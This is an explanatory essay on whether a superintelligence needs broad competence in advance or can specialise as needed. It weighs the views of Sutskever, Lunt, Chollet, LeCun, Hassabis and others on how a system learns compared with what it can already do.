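# Whether a superintelligence must be general in advance or can specialise as needed

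## What it means to be general, specialised or able to specialise

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human performance. Since the 1960s, most writers on the subject have pictured a mind that outdoes people at nearly everything, but some researchers now describe a system that starts with a modest set of abilities and becomes expert in a particular field when needed. The disagreement matters in practice because today's language models learn from an enormous range of text before anyone sets them a task, and it is not obvious that this is the right preparation for excelling at one thing.

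Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, described a system that would specialise after deployment when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" but does not know very much. People would send it to work as a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job there through a period of trial and error.

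Suppose a hospital takes the system on as a radiologist. On the first morning it reads scans worse than a junior trainee does, but the hospital expects it to outperform every consultant by the end of the month. To do that, it must surely start with language, some form of vision, and enough general knowledge to understand what a patient is. That may be sufficient if it has a very good way of learning. Or it may need to have already read most of the medical literature, along with a good deal of physics and statistics, in which case "15-year-old" is a misleading description.

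### Competence and learning capacity

The hospital is asking about two properties, competence and learning capacity, that people ordinarily mix up when they talk about intelligence. Competence is what a system can do without further learning. Learning capacity is how quickly, and over what range of tasks, it can gain new competence. A pocket calculator is very competent at arithmetic but has no learning capacity. Sutskever's teenager has little competence but, by stipulation, more learning capacity than any human. When Patel contrasted a finished mind that knows how to do every job with one that can learn to do every job, Sutskever agreed that he meant the second.

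*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to sort the many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser and more popular term for AI that matches or exceeds people. One axis runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it requires systems that can already do the tasks, over a fairly narrow range. Goldfeder and colleagues instead aim for a system that can learn, adapting to exceed humans at any human task and to perform useful tasks that no human can.

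"General" can describe what a system can do or what it can learn, and people switch between the two meanings without noticing. Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Yet when Hassabis defends the generality of the human brain, he argues that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's two statements are compatible, but they concern different properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

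Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the learning end partly because they think progress there is easier to measure. A tester can measure learning capacity by timing how long a system takes to acquire a new skill, whereas establishing competence across the board requires a benchmark for every task, and the list of tasks never stops growing. The advantage is smaller than it looks, since somebody still has to decide which new skills to test.

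The best-known definition of superintelligence is most naturally read as describing what an intellect can already do, rather than what it could learn to do. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. "Smarter" could refer to either ability, but Bostrom judges by present performance when he excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

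Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, thought this was a mistake. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing superintelligence*, he distinguished general learning from universal competence and said that people had misconstrued what intelligence means. A later update, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, repeats the claim that standard definitions of superintelligence "conflate learning with competence". Bostrom's 2014 book leaves some room for the distinction. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 5*, the book allows that different forms of superintelligence would differ in "direct reach" because they would be good at different tasks, but would share the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually give rise to the others. Direct reach is close to competence, but indirect reach is wider than learning capacity because it includes whatever a system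 could do by building a different system.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives an account at the opposite end from Bostrom's definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over some scope of tasks. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. A full measurement has to account for what the system started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how much the test differs from anything it practised.

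Chollet makes the point formally by splitting a learner into two parts: an "intelligent system" and the "skill program" it produces, which does the task. When a network learns to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task returns a score and some feedback. The intelligent system then revises itself and writes a new program. For the evaluation, testers freeze the last program and give it new situations, with no further involvement from the intelligent system. Competence is therefore a property of the skill program, while intelligence is a property of the system that writes it. Chollet adds that the freeze is only for measurement, and that in real life the whole system keeps adapting.

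Chollet's definition is this elaborate because developers can "buy" skill with large amounts of data. He gives the example of a lookup table that stores past situations with a suitable action for each, and responds to a new situation by finding the nearest old one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would have almost no power to generalise. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet also thought in 2019 that deep networks in general were something like elaborate lookup tables. Later models have cast doubt on that view, but his argument about skill does not depend on it.

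On its first day, the hospital's new recruit fails Bostrom's test because it is a worse radiologist than the humans around it and a worse lawyer than most lawyers. By Chollet's measure, it may already be the most intelligent system in existence. An enormous lookup table covering every occupation, built with an unlimited budget, would outperform people in practically every field. Bostrom could exclude it only by denying that it is an intellect, while Chollet would put it near the bottom of his scale.

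Neither definition has to be the right one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself offers his definition as a useful one for measuring progress, not as the one true account.

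Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts, but speed does not account for what the system already knew. Suppose two systems both reach expert level in radiology in a week, and one of them had read every medical journal beforehand. They would score the same on speed. Chollet would rate the less well-read system higher because it did more with less, but the difference would not matter to a hospital that needs its scans read. If wide reading is what makes a system quick to learn, then any system that meets a requirement for fast adaptation will, in practice, need breadth in advance.

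A system that can specialise can also become general over time, provided it keeps what it learns. Patel suggested to Sutskever that many copies of one model could learn different jobs at once and pool the results, which human workers cannot do. The resulting single model would be able to do every job in the economy. It would then meet Bostrom's definition, although it fell far short of it at the start.

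### How a present model comes by its abilities

A large language model is a neural network that uses a vast set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build one in stages, which differ in who or what decides which patterns the model should learn.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The training program shows the model a snippet of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It then compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the size of the error, called the loss. No human has to label anything, because the correct answer is already in the text, so the method is called self-supervised learning. Nobody has to think hard about which data to use either. As Sutskever told Patel, the answer was "everything". (Developers do filter the text, but they still aim to cover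 most of what people write about.) The resulting model can continue a good medical report or a bad one, depending on how the report begins.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose, such as well-answered questions or expert readings of scans.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a high score rather than to match text. In Sutskever's description, the model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of actions or steps of thought before producing a solution. The solution is then graded, and the grade becomes a training signal for every step. The grader may be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model that has learned to imitate human ratings. Unlike pretraining, this requires developers to decide which problems to set and what counts as success. Sutskever says that, from what he hears, every company has teams that only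 produce new problem environments.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still improve at a task by using material in its input, such as a rulebook or a few worked examples. This is called in-context learning. The improvement ends with the conversation unless someone saves the material and supplies it again.

A hospital using a present-day model could take any of these routes. It could rely on what the model learned about radiology in pretraining, fine-tune it on the hospital's own scans, reward it for correct diagnoses, or give it the department's manual. There is still dispute over how much a model must learn in the early, indiscriminate pretraining stage before the later stages can succeed.

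### When breadth arrives, and who does the selecting

People often treat two questions in that dispute as one. The first is whether a system must have broad competence before any task demands it, or can acquire each competence when a task calls for it. The second is whether a learner must keep only the patterns that matter for some purpose and drop the rest as it learns, or can take in everything and sort it later.

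An answer to one does not settle the other. A system could learn only a few fields, and learn every pattern in them, useless ones included. Another could range over all of human knowledge and be choosy throughout. The three positions in the debate combine the answers differently:

| Position | Must breadth come before the demand? | Must the learner discriminate as it learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective learner | No, apart from some fundamentals | Yes |
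| Breadth first | Yes | No, selection can come afterwards |
| Specialists to order | Not within any one system | No, developers can select for it |

In *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, the software developer Taylor Lunt (2025) argues for a learner that selects what it learns, and calls the goal "specializable intelligence". A seven-year-old learns from an addition problem and ignores a calculus problem, whereas a model in pretraining is penalised for every pattern it fails to predict, regardless of the pattern's value. In Lunt's view, a learner that cannot judge what is worth learning will not become superintelligent, however much data it gets. Goldfeder and colleagues also want a system that specialises as needed, but they recommend self-supervised learning as a way to acquire generic knowledge, provided the model predicts compact representations of the world instead of raw detail.

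People who favour starting with breadth think the model's power comes from the indiscriminate pretraining stage. Sutskever does not share their conclusion, but he explains its appeal by noting that more pretraining made a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. If that holds, there is little point in guessing beforehand which patterns will matter, because fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a well-written prompt can bring out the useful ones afterwards.

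Drexler argues that developers can build specialised systems as needed. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (FHI) published an early version of this argument in 2015, in a technical report that separates learning capacity from domain knowledge. Developers control what information a problem-solver receives and retains, so the resulting system may be superintelligent within its domain but knows little outside it. Because people select the information, the system itself need not judge what matters.

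Sutskever's view is hard to classify. He wants a learner, but expects it to have a foundation of skills. He also thinks people learn so well because of some machine learning principle that present models lack, though when asked what it was, he said that circumstances made it hard to discuss.

The disagreement about breadth is partly one of degree. Lunt would install fundamentals in advance, such as language, vision, logic and "common knowledge", and common knowledge covers a lot. Present language models acquire it by reading nearly everything, which is the procedure Lunt objects to. Anyone who accepts Lunt's list, and has no other way to supply what is on it, has therefore accepted considerable breadth before the first task.

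## The case for a learner that selects what matters and specialises as needed

Lunt's list of fundamentals comes out of a complaint about how developers train language models. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, which Lunt posted to the forum LessWrong on 7 November 2025, begins with a point that few people in the field would dispute: a neural network learns well when the training procedure can reliably measure how bad each output is. Training for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, did this by comparing the move the network preferred with the best move that a search through possible continuations could find. Pretraining compares a language model's output with whatever the author of the text happened to write next, which is a much odder standard.

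### Why learning everything looks wasteful

By that standard, a model keeps improving only by learning more of the patterns in the text, starting with the most common, whether or not anybody cares about them. Lunt grants that the model abstracts and generalises as well as memorising. It might come to understand deeply how weak chess players went wrong in the 1970s, but the problem is that this would use some of its capacity.

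The argument also requires that most patterns in most data are worthless and that a model has limited capacity and compute for learning. If both are true, a model that learns indiscriminately will be worse at the things people care about than a model of the same size that concentrated on them. Lunt expects the gap to be large, because people care about so little of what there is to learn. On this view, general superintelligence would take "literally astronomical compute", while a specialisable one would take far less.

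Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument about resources. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks, the amount for each task falls to zero. (Both works also rely on the no free lunch theorems, which establish, roughly, that no single learning method is best for every problem.) The energy argument is valid, but nobody proposes to train on an infinite number of tasks. The text that people have written is large and finite, and much of it is related. Learning all of it could take a ruinous amount of energy or a trivial amount, and we can't tell which from an argument about infinitely many tasks.

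The premise about worthless patterns is also hard to apply, because a pattern that is worthless now may matter later. Lunt gives the example of the grain in a wooden floor, which is irrelevant to someone talking about politics in the room but essential to someone painting a picture of it. This is a problem for critics of broad learning, since a system that keeps everything will at least have the grain when somebody asks for a painting. But it is also the best reason to want a system that specialises when a task arrives, because nobody can choose the right narrow training set in advance without knowing what will matter.

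Lunt thinks that even a brilliant system could not do a task of any real complexity by working everything out from first principles, with neither broad knowledge nor a period of learning. To play a hard game well, a system has to play it many times, in reality or in simulation, and skill at other games won't greatly reduce the practice it needs. The hospital's new radiologist would therefore have to look at a great many scans, however intelligent it was.

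Lunt cites people as evidence that a mind can work this way. Psychologists designed objects called greebles, which obey about as many constraints as human faces do but look completely alien, and trained volunteers to tell them apart. The volunteers learned to do this reliably, and came to see each greeble as a whole instead of inspecting its parts. Lunt concludes that "we can do anything" as long as we can find patterns and use those to look for further patterns.

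Greebles are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Evolution can't have prepared people for greebles specifically, but it did prepare them for faces, and the psychologists gave greebles a face-like structure. Lunt's general test of human adaptability is also lenient, since it requires only that a person given any task and enough time do better than someone acting at random. A superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard.

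### Values as the filter

People discard almost everything they perceive, and Lunt thinks their values decide what they keep. Evolution supplied a basic brain architecture and a set of things to care about. Within a lifetime, Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, and a person picks up specific knowledge in line with those values. Both parts are necessary on this account. Hebbian learning reinforces whichever thoughts already occur, so without values to direct it, a network would get better at thinking arbitrary thoughts.

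Sutskever told Patel about a case that lends some support to the same view. A man who lost his capacity for emotion after a stroke or an accident remained articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggested that evolution has hardcoded emotions into people's "value function", and that people may need them to be effective at all.

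The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a function that estimates, for each situation in a task, the total reward the system can expect from there on. Without one, a system that takes thousands of steps to solve a problem learns nothing until a grader scores the final answer. A value function lets the system conclude after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, and immediately mark down the decision that led there. Patel raised a doubt from a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek that a model may struggle to learn which half-finished lines of thought are promising, because the possible lines are so varied. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

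Sutskever thinks people's value function takes the place of an external teacher. A teenager learning to drive immediately senses how badly it is going, without getting a score after each corner, and can drive after about ten hours of practice.

A value function measures how well a learner is doing, whereas the values Lunt is asking for identify what is worth learning about. The two overlap, since a driver who feels a corner go wrong will probably attend to the steering and ignore the colour of the dashboard. But a system could judge its own performance very well and still store every detail of the dashboard. Sutskever doesn't treat the value function as the missing ingredient. He said that anything a system can do with one, it can do without one, only more slowly. He also thought pretraining might produce something like a value function, though this wasn't obvious to him.

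He is impressed by how robust the human version is. With a few exceptions, such as addiction, it guides people well in a world very different from the one in which it evolved. He suspects this is because emotions are simple. Complicated mechanisms can be very useful, in his view, but simple ones are useful in more situations. Hunger, though, is a simple mechanism that now misleads many people, because food is abundant. A few crude preferences that work in nearly every field would suit a system that has to specialise in whatever comes up.

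Nobody knows how to write such preferences down. Sutskever finds it easy to imagine evolution connecting a pleasant smell to a reward, but he called it a mystery how evolution made people care about their social standing. People have no sensor for social standing, and a large part of the brain has to work to detect it. He considered whether the genome marks a location in the brain and makes people care about whatever happens there, but rejected the idea because people who lose half of their brain to surgery in childhood still have all the usual regions in the remaining half.

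Goldfeder and colleagues face a version of the same problem in defining their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Outside the human range, SAI has to adapt only to tasks "that have utility". They added that phrase to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but admit they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards, and leave the choice to other work because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

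The utility of tasks doesn't seem separate from the definition of SAI, given that the paper measures SAI by speed of adaptation. Suppose one system learns drug design in a day and litigation in a year, and another does the reverse. Which is closer to SAI depends entirely on how useful drugs and lawsuits are. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the system must be able to learn. In the abstract, it must exceed humans at anything *important* that they do, but the definition in the main text covers any human task.

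Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify how to measure the speed of learning, though they mention efficiency and realistic limits on resources. One system might learn radiology in a week from ten million scans, and another in a month from a thousand. A hospital might well prefer the second, particularly if the condition it cares about is rare.

### What human learning is evidence of

The most persuasive reason to think a better learner than current models is possible is that people seem to learn better. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that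 the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student had "it", which doesn't explain the difference.

An obvious objection is that the second student inherited the benefits of practice through evolution. Sutskever accepted this for vision, hearing and movement. He was sure that at five, despite spending most of his time at his parents' house, he could recognise cars well enough to drive. An enormous inheritance from ancestors who needed to see might explain that, but nobody's ancestors needed to write software. He argued that if people learn quickly and reliably in fields that did not exist until recently, a complicated set of inherited assumptions is a less likely explanation than that people "might have just better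 machine learning, period".

The inference is stronger against inherited skill in a particular subject than against inherited general abilities. Evolution can't have given people a knack for calculus, but it may have given them abilities that calculus uses, such as language, spatial reasoning and keeping track of several steps at once. In that case the human advantage would lie partly in those inherited abilities. Sutskever himself raised a different doubt. Human neurons may do more computation than people think, so part of what looks like a better learning principle might simply be more computation.

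Goldfeder and colleagues want the same kind of system but read the human evidence differently. They think people are excellent at adapting to the tasks that mattered in evolution and poor at adapting far beyond them. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, because writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. Sutskever takes people's skill at recent inventions as a sign of how well they learn, while Goldfeder and colleagues think it only looks impressive by a low standard. Both could be right, since people may become competent from very few examples and then stop improving at what would be a beginner's level for a machine. A designer would want a system that learns from as few examples but keeps improving.

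Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, takes the argument from human learning much further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends a scenario in which a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thinks this is possible because intelligence has a fairly simple core algorithm that researchers have yet to find, and he takes the human cortex as proof that it exists. In his view, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and there wasn't much evolution between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used that one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets.

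Byrnes reaches a conclusion about work similar to Sutskever's. He points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to take up industrial design can figure it out. He expects a future AI to learn occupations the same way, without a separate project to gather data and build practice environments for each one.

The size of the genome limits how complicated the instructions for building a learner can be, but not how much experience the learner then needs. People invented rockets collectively over thousands of years, by writing things down and reading what others had written, and a brain with the same design but no library would not have got far. The genome argument also doesn't establish whether the core algorithm selects what to learn. A short set of instructions could just as easily describe a learner that tries to predict everything it encounters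 and leaves another part of the brain to decide what is important.

### Why the usual repairs might not work

Lunt considers 14 ways of improving present systems and guesses that none will lead to superintelligence. Several fail because they leave the objective unchanged. Showing the model easy material before hard material (curriculum learning) may speed up training, but the model still has to predict all of it. More computing power will keep reducing the loss, but with smaller and smaller gains in useful ability.

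Better data would help in practice, but Lunt argues that even a very good dataset consists mostly of things a learner should discard, and that preparing a perfect one would mean extracting exactly the patterns people care about. Whoever could do that would already have the intelligence they were trying to build. This problem arises only for a perfect dataset. A developer who removes half the useless data still gets a better model, and may be able to use it to find some of the rest.

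Lunt thinks training on human feedback comes too late because by then the model can only work with the abstractions it has already formed. Lunt has a similar complaint about meta-learning, in which an outer process searches for a model that is good at learning and an inner process trains it on particular tasks. In the example Lunt had read, evolution chose the network's starting state, and ordinary gradient descent then adjusted its weights to reduce the loss. Lunt calls this evolving "good initial conditions for an idiot". That seems too dismissive, because an outer process that rewards learning the useful parts of a task from few examples selects for the disposition Lunt wants, whatever the inner process is. Lunt's own best guess at a promising approach, evolving networks inspired by the brain, also has an outer process that selects learners.

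A commenter on the post disputed another of its claims, that a smaller model can't usefully judge a larger one. The commenter argued that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weak judge that rejects bad proofs can train a student to surpass it. Lunt agreed that this could work when the judge has something specific and objective to check, but still doubted that a small model could judge whether an answer was good in general.

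That concession applies to a lot of current training. When a program checks the answers to mathematical problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones, developers are selecting what the model learns for a purpose, so it no longer learns every pattern equally. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people were posting online, companies were by then spending more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Lunt could still say that reinforcement learning works on abstractions from indiscriminate pretraining, but would need to show that those abstractions are the bottleneck.

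The same commenter objected more bluntly that AI systems train on so much more data than a human ever sees, with so much more computing power, that they would know more about the world than any person even if their learning algorithm were hundreds of times worse than the brain's. Lunt agreed that enough data and computing power could overcome the inefficiency, but suspected that this would be very difficult, and said that a proof would have gone into a white paper instead of a blog post. This reply weakens the post's claim that models which don't discriminate will never lead to superintelligence. The remaining claim is that they may need impractical amounts of data and computing power, and Lunt doesn't estimate how much they would need.

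In-context learning looks like the most direct challenge, since it lets a present-day model pick up a task as it arises, without training on it. Lunt answers that models think with their weights, which hold the abstractions they reason with. This limits how deeply a model can think about a subject for which it has no abstractions.

Byrnes gives a fuller version of this argument in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose a language model's training data contains no linear algebra, and nothing that depends on it. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail if it were given several linear algebra textbooks as input and asked to build on them. A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix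 multiplication first, and Byrnes thinks there are more steps of this kind than the stack can complete in one pass. For the next token, the model starts again with the same weights and the same books it can't understand, and writing notes to itself only adds to the text. A student's brain would change as she read the same books, and after a few weeks she would begin to understand them.

One commenter replied that the notes could preserve the progress. If the model writes an explanation of matrices that suits it, its lower layers can process that explanation quickly on the next pass, and the stored results will work much like changed weights. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such notes. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this, but thought AI research might not require it because pretraining already covers the relevant fields thoroughly. Byrnes said nobody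 had run the experiment.

Even if Byrnes is right, he has shown only that a model with fixed weights can't learn a deep new subject from its input. He says a system that keeps collecting data and updating its weights might or might not work. Lunt thinks such updating is necessary but not enough, because a model that tries to keep everything will have more to fit in.

Opinions differ widely on how hard the remaining problem is. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a human, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed. It also reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

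*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) points out that the industry's spending fits badly with such optimism. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or construct financial models in Excel. If models will soon teach themselves on the job, there is no point in training them in those skills beforehand. This is suggestive, but a company with customers this year might reasonably pay for Excel training even if it expected that training to be obsolete next year.

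### Whether self-supervised learning is the culprit

Lunt wants machines similar to those Goldfeder and colleagues want, but they disagree about whether self-supervised learning, the main method of training present models, can produce them. In *Halfhaven Digest 4* (Lunt, 2025), a round-up of blog posts, Lunt calls self-supervised learning "as a whole" a dead end. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend it because people can't label enough data to supply the generic knowledge a system needs before it specialises. They also cite image-recognition research in which it matched or beat training on labels, even where labels were plentiful.

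They blame something narrower, which is generating an answer one token at a time. Yann LeCun, a co-author and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has expressed the worry as a formula. If each token has a probability *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens comes out right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that any mistake ruins the answer. These assumptions don't hold for a model that notices a mistake and goes back to correct it, and a model has the most opportunity to do that in long answers.

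As an alternative, Goldfeder and colleagues propose predicting compact summaries. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, LeCun's design for doing this throws out unnecessary information. That sounds like the selection Lunt wants, but a summary can leave out unpredictable detail and still keep much that is predictable and useless. Lunt hasn't looked closely at predictive coding, a related idea from neuroscience in which a system learns by minimising surprise, but expects it to have the same fault as language models.

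Lunt would prefer developers to train a system on arbitrary games until it was good at picking up new ones, and only then teach it specific games, such as "speaking English". Language would be an early specialisation. Lunt warns that any promising system of this kind will look like a failure at first, because researchers judge new methods by how well they predict text, and a learner that ignores most of the text will do badly on that measure. The warning is fair, but it also means that a promising system will be hard to tell from a bad one. Lunt thinks evolution could produce such a learner, though very inefficiently, and has no idea what a more efficient method would be.

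## The case for learning broadly first and selecting afterwards

People who favour starting with breadth think selection can wait, because prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning pick out the useful patterns after pretraining. If they are right, nobody has to find a more efficient method than evolution for producing selective learners.

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives an example of wasteful learning that also shows how selecting after broad learning works. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the next move in every chess game on record. The model learns to play both well and badly, and to choose openings that suit the decade of the game. A user who wants its best moves may have to tell it to pretend to be Magnus Carlsen. Lunt counts this as a defect, but it is easy to work around, since the user needs to know only that Carlsen is good at chess.

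An ideal predictor would treat the instruction as evidence about who is playing. If *k* stands for a kind of player, its prediction is a weighted average:

P(move | text) = Σₖ P(*k* | text) × P(move | text, *k*)

Say grandmasters played 1% of the recorded games. With no clue about the players, grandmaster habits get about 1% of the weight in the average. With Carlsen's name at the top they get nearly all of it, and what the model knows about weak players drops out of the prediction. (A real network only approximates this, and it still has to store the weak players somewhere, which is Lunt's complaint.)

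Fine-tuning on grandmaster games would make the shift permanent. Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good play, only a way to recognise success, but it depends heavily on what the model can already do. If a pretrained model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a few thousand attempts will produce some successes to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a trillion, there will probably never be a success to reinforce. Broad pretraining is therefore valuable even to somebody who cares about a single field, provided that training on material from outside the field makes a good attempt more likely. Otherwise, a model pretrained only on mathematics would be just as useful to a mathematician.

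Pretraining is also more selective than it looks, because writers have already left out much of what they considered irrelevant. Lunt points out that officials recording a chess game leave out whether the pieces were wooden and whether anybody coughed. Nearly all writing is selective in this way. A radiologist's report mentions the shadow on the lung and omits the colour of the gown, so a model that learns to predict such reports learns something about what radiologists consider relevant.

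Lunt still thinks the chess record is mostly waste, because it takes up several gigabytes, whereas Stockfish, a program that beats any human, fits in 3 or 4 megabytes. But Stockfish's size reflects how little information a program needs to win at chess once somebody has found that information, not how much a learner has to look at to find it.

The argument about authors is much weaker for a robot with a camera, since nobody has edited what the camera sees. Yann LeCun made a related point at Davos in January 2026, when he attributed the success of language models to language being easy and contrasted it with the physical world (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

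### The dispute over whether general intelligence exists

LeCun thinks the idea of a general system is confused. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 15 December 2025), he dismissed a plan for superintelligence that closely resembles the one above: train language models on more data, hire thousands of people to teach them afterwards, and adjust the reinforcement learning.

LeCun also said on the podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. He added that computers could solve calculus problems decades ago, while robots still can't do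 what any cat can.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, which is the practical lesson of the no free lunch theorems. But he argued that the brain's architecture allows it, in theory, to learn anything computable. He called the brain an approximate Turing machine, and said the same of AI foundation models, the large, broadly trained models that include today's language models. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

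LeCun gives his considered answer in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues. They take "universal intelligence" from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who used it to mean the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They understand Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They deny that people have either, because the brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, even if it is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

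### What the Turing-machine argument establishes

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a simple set of rules and has unlimited tape to write on. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any other computer can if given the right program.

Universality of this kind is surprisingly common. The *'computability' directory* on Gwern.net lists a 2026 paper on building a universal computer inside Jira, the task-tracking software, and a 2025 paper on computing with billiards. But being able to run any program is different from being able to find the program a task requires, and learning consists mostly of finding it.

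In principle, a universal machine can also find the program it needs. It can try every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one fits the data, taking turns among them so that a program that never stops doesn't hold up the rest. In practice this takes far too long. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so a search for a program of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, could involve about 10⁹⁰ candidates, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

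Any finite system that learns at a useful speed must therefore favour some programs over others, which will make it better at some tasks than others. Hassabis concedes this. His argument shows at most that the brain's basic design doesn't exclude any computable task, if we ignore its limits. It doesn't show whether a system would take a month or billions of years to learn a particular job, such as radiology.

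LeCun's point about the tiny fraction of functions is correct, but it isn't much use to the hospital either. There are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, or about 18 billion billion. A rule for sorting them into two groups has to give a yes or a no for each image, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 18 billion billion. A brain that could store 10¹⁶ bits, which is a generous allowance, could represent at most 2 raised to the power of 10¹⁶ of these rules, a tiny fraction of the total. But almost all of the rules are arbitrary lists of yeses and noes that nobody has any use for, so a system could miss nearly every possible function and still be able to learn everything that people will ever ask of it.

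The stronger part of Hassabis's case is the historical evidence. People invented chess and the 747, although evolution hadn't prepared them specifically for either. This is evidence that people can learn a wide range of things, but not of what a learner needs to know beforehand. The engineers who designed the 747 had also spent many years in education. Hassabis doesn't think broad training is enough, either. Kahn reports that in January 2026 Hassabis said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and listed learning from a few examples and learning continuously among the gaps. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, takes a similar view in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He thinks the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, but that they still can't learn from experience.

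### General intelligence as ability across fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a more modest idea of generality that avoids both of these arguments. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People can learn a huge variety of fields for which they have no instincts, and chimpanzees mostly can't. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for whatever explains this difference.

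Yudkowsky doesn't expect a general intelligence to solve every problem. A secure cryptographic hash, for example, scrambles a message so thoroughly that no mind in the physical universe could recover it. He thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude from such cases that the range of things people can learn is unremarkable. That seems a fair answer to LeCun, whose count of functions would apply equally to people and chimpanzees.

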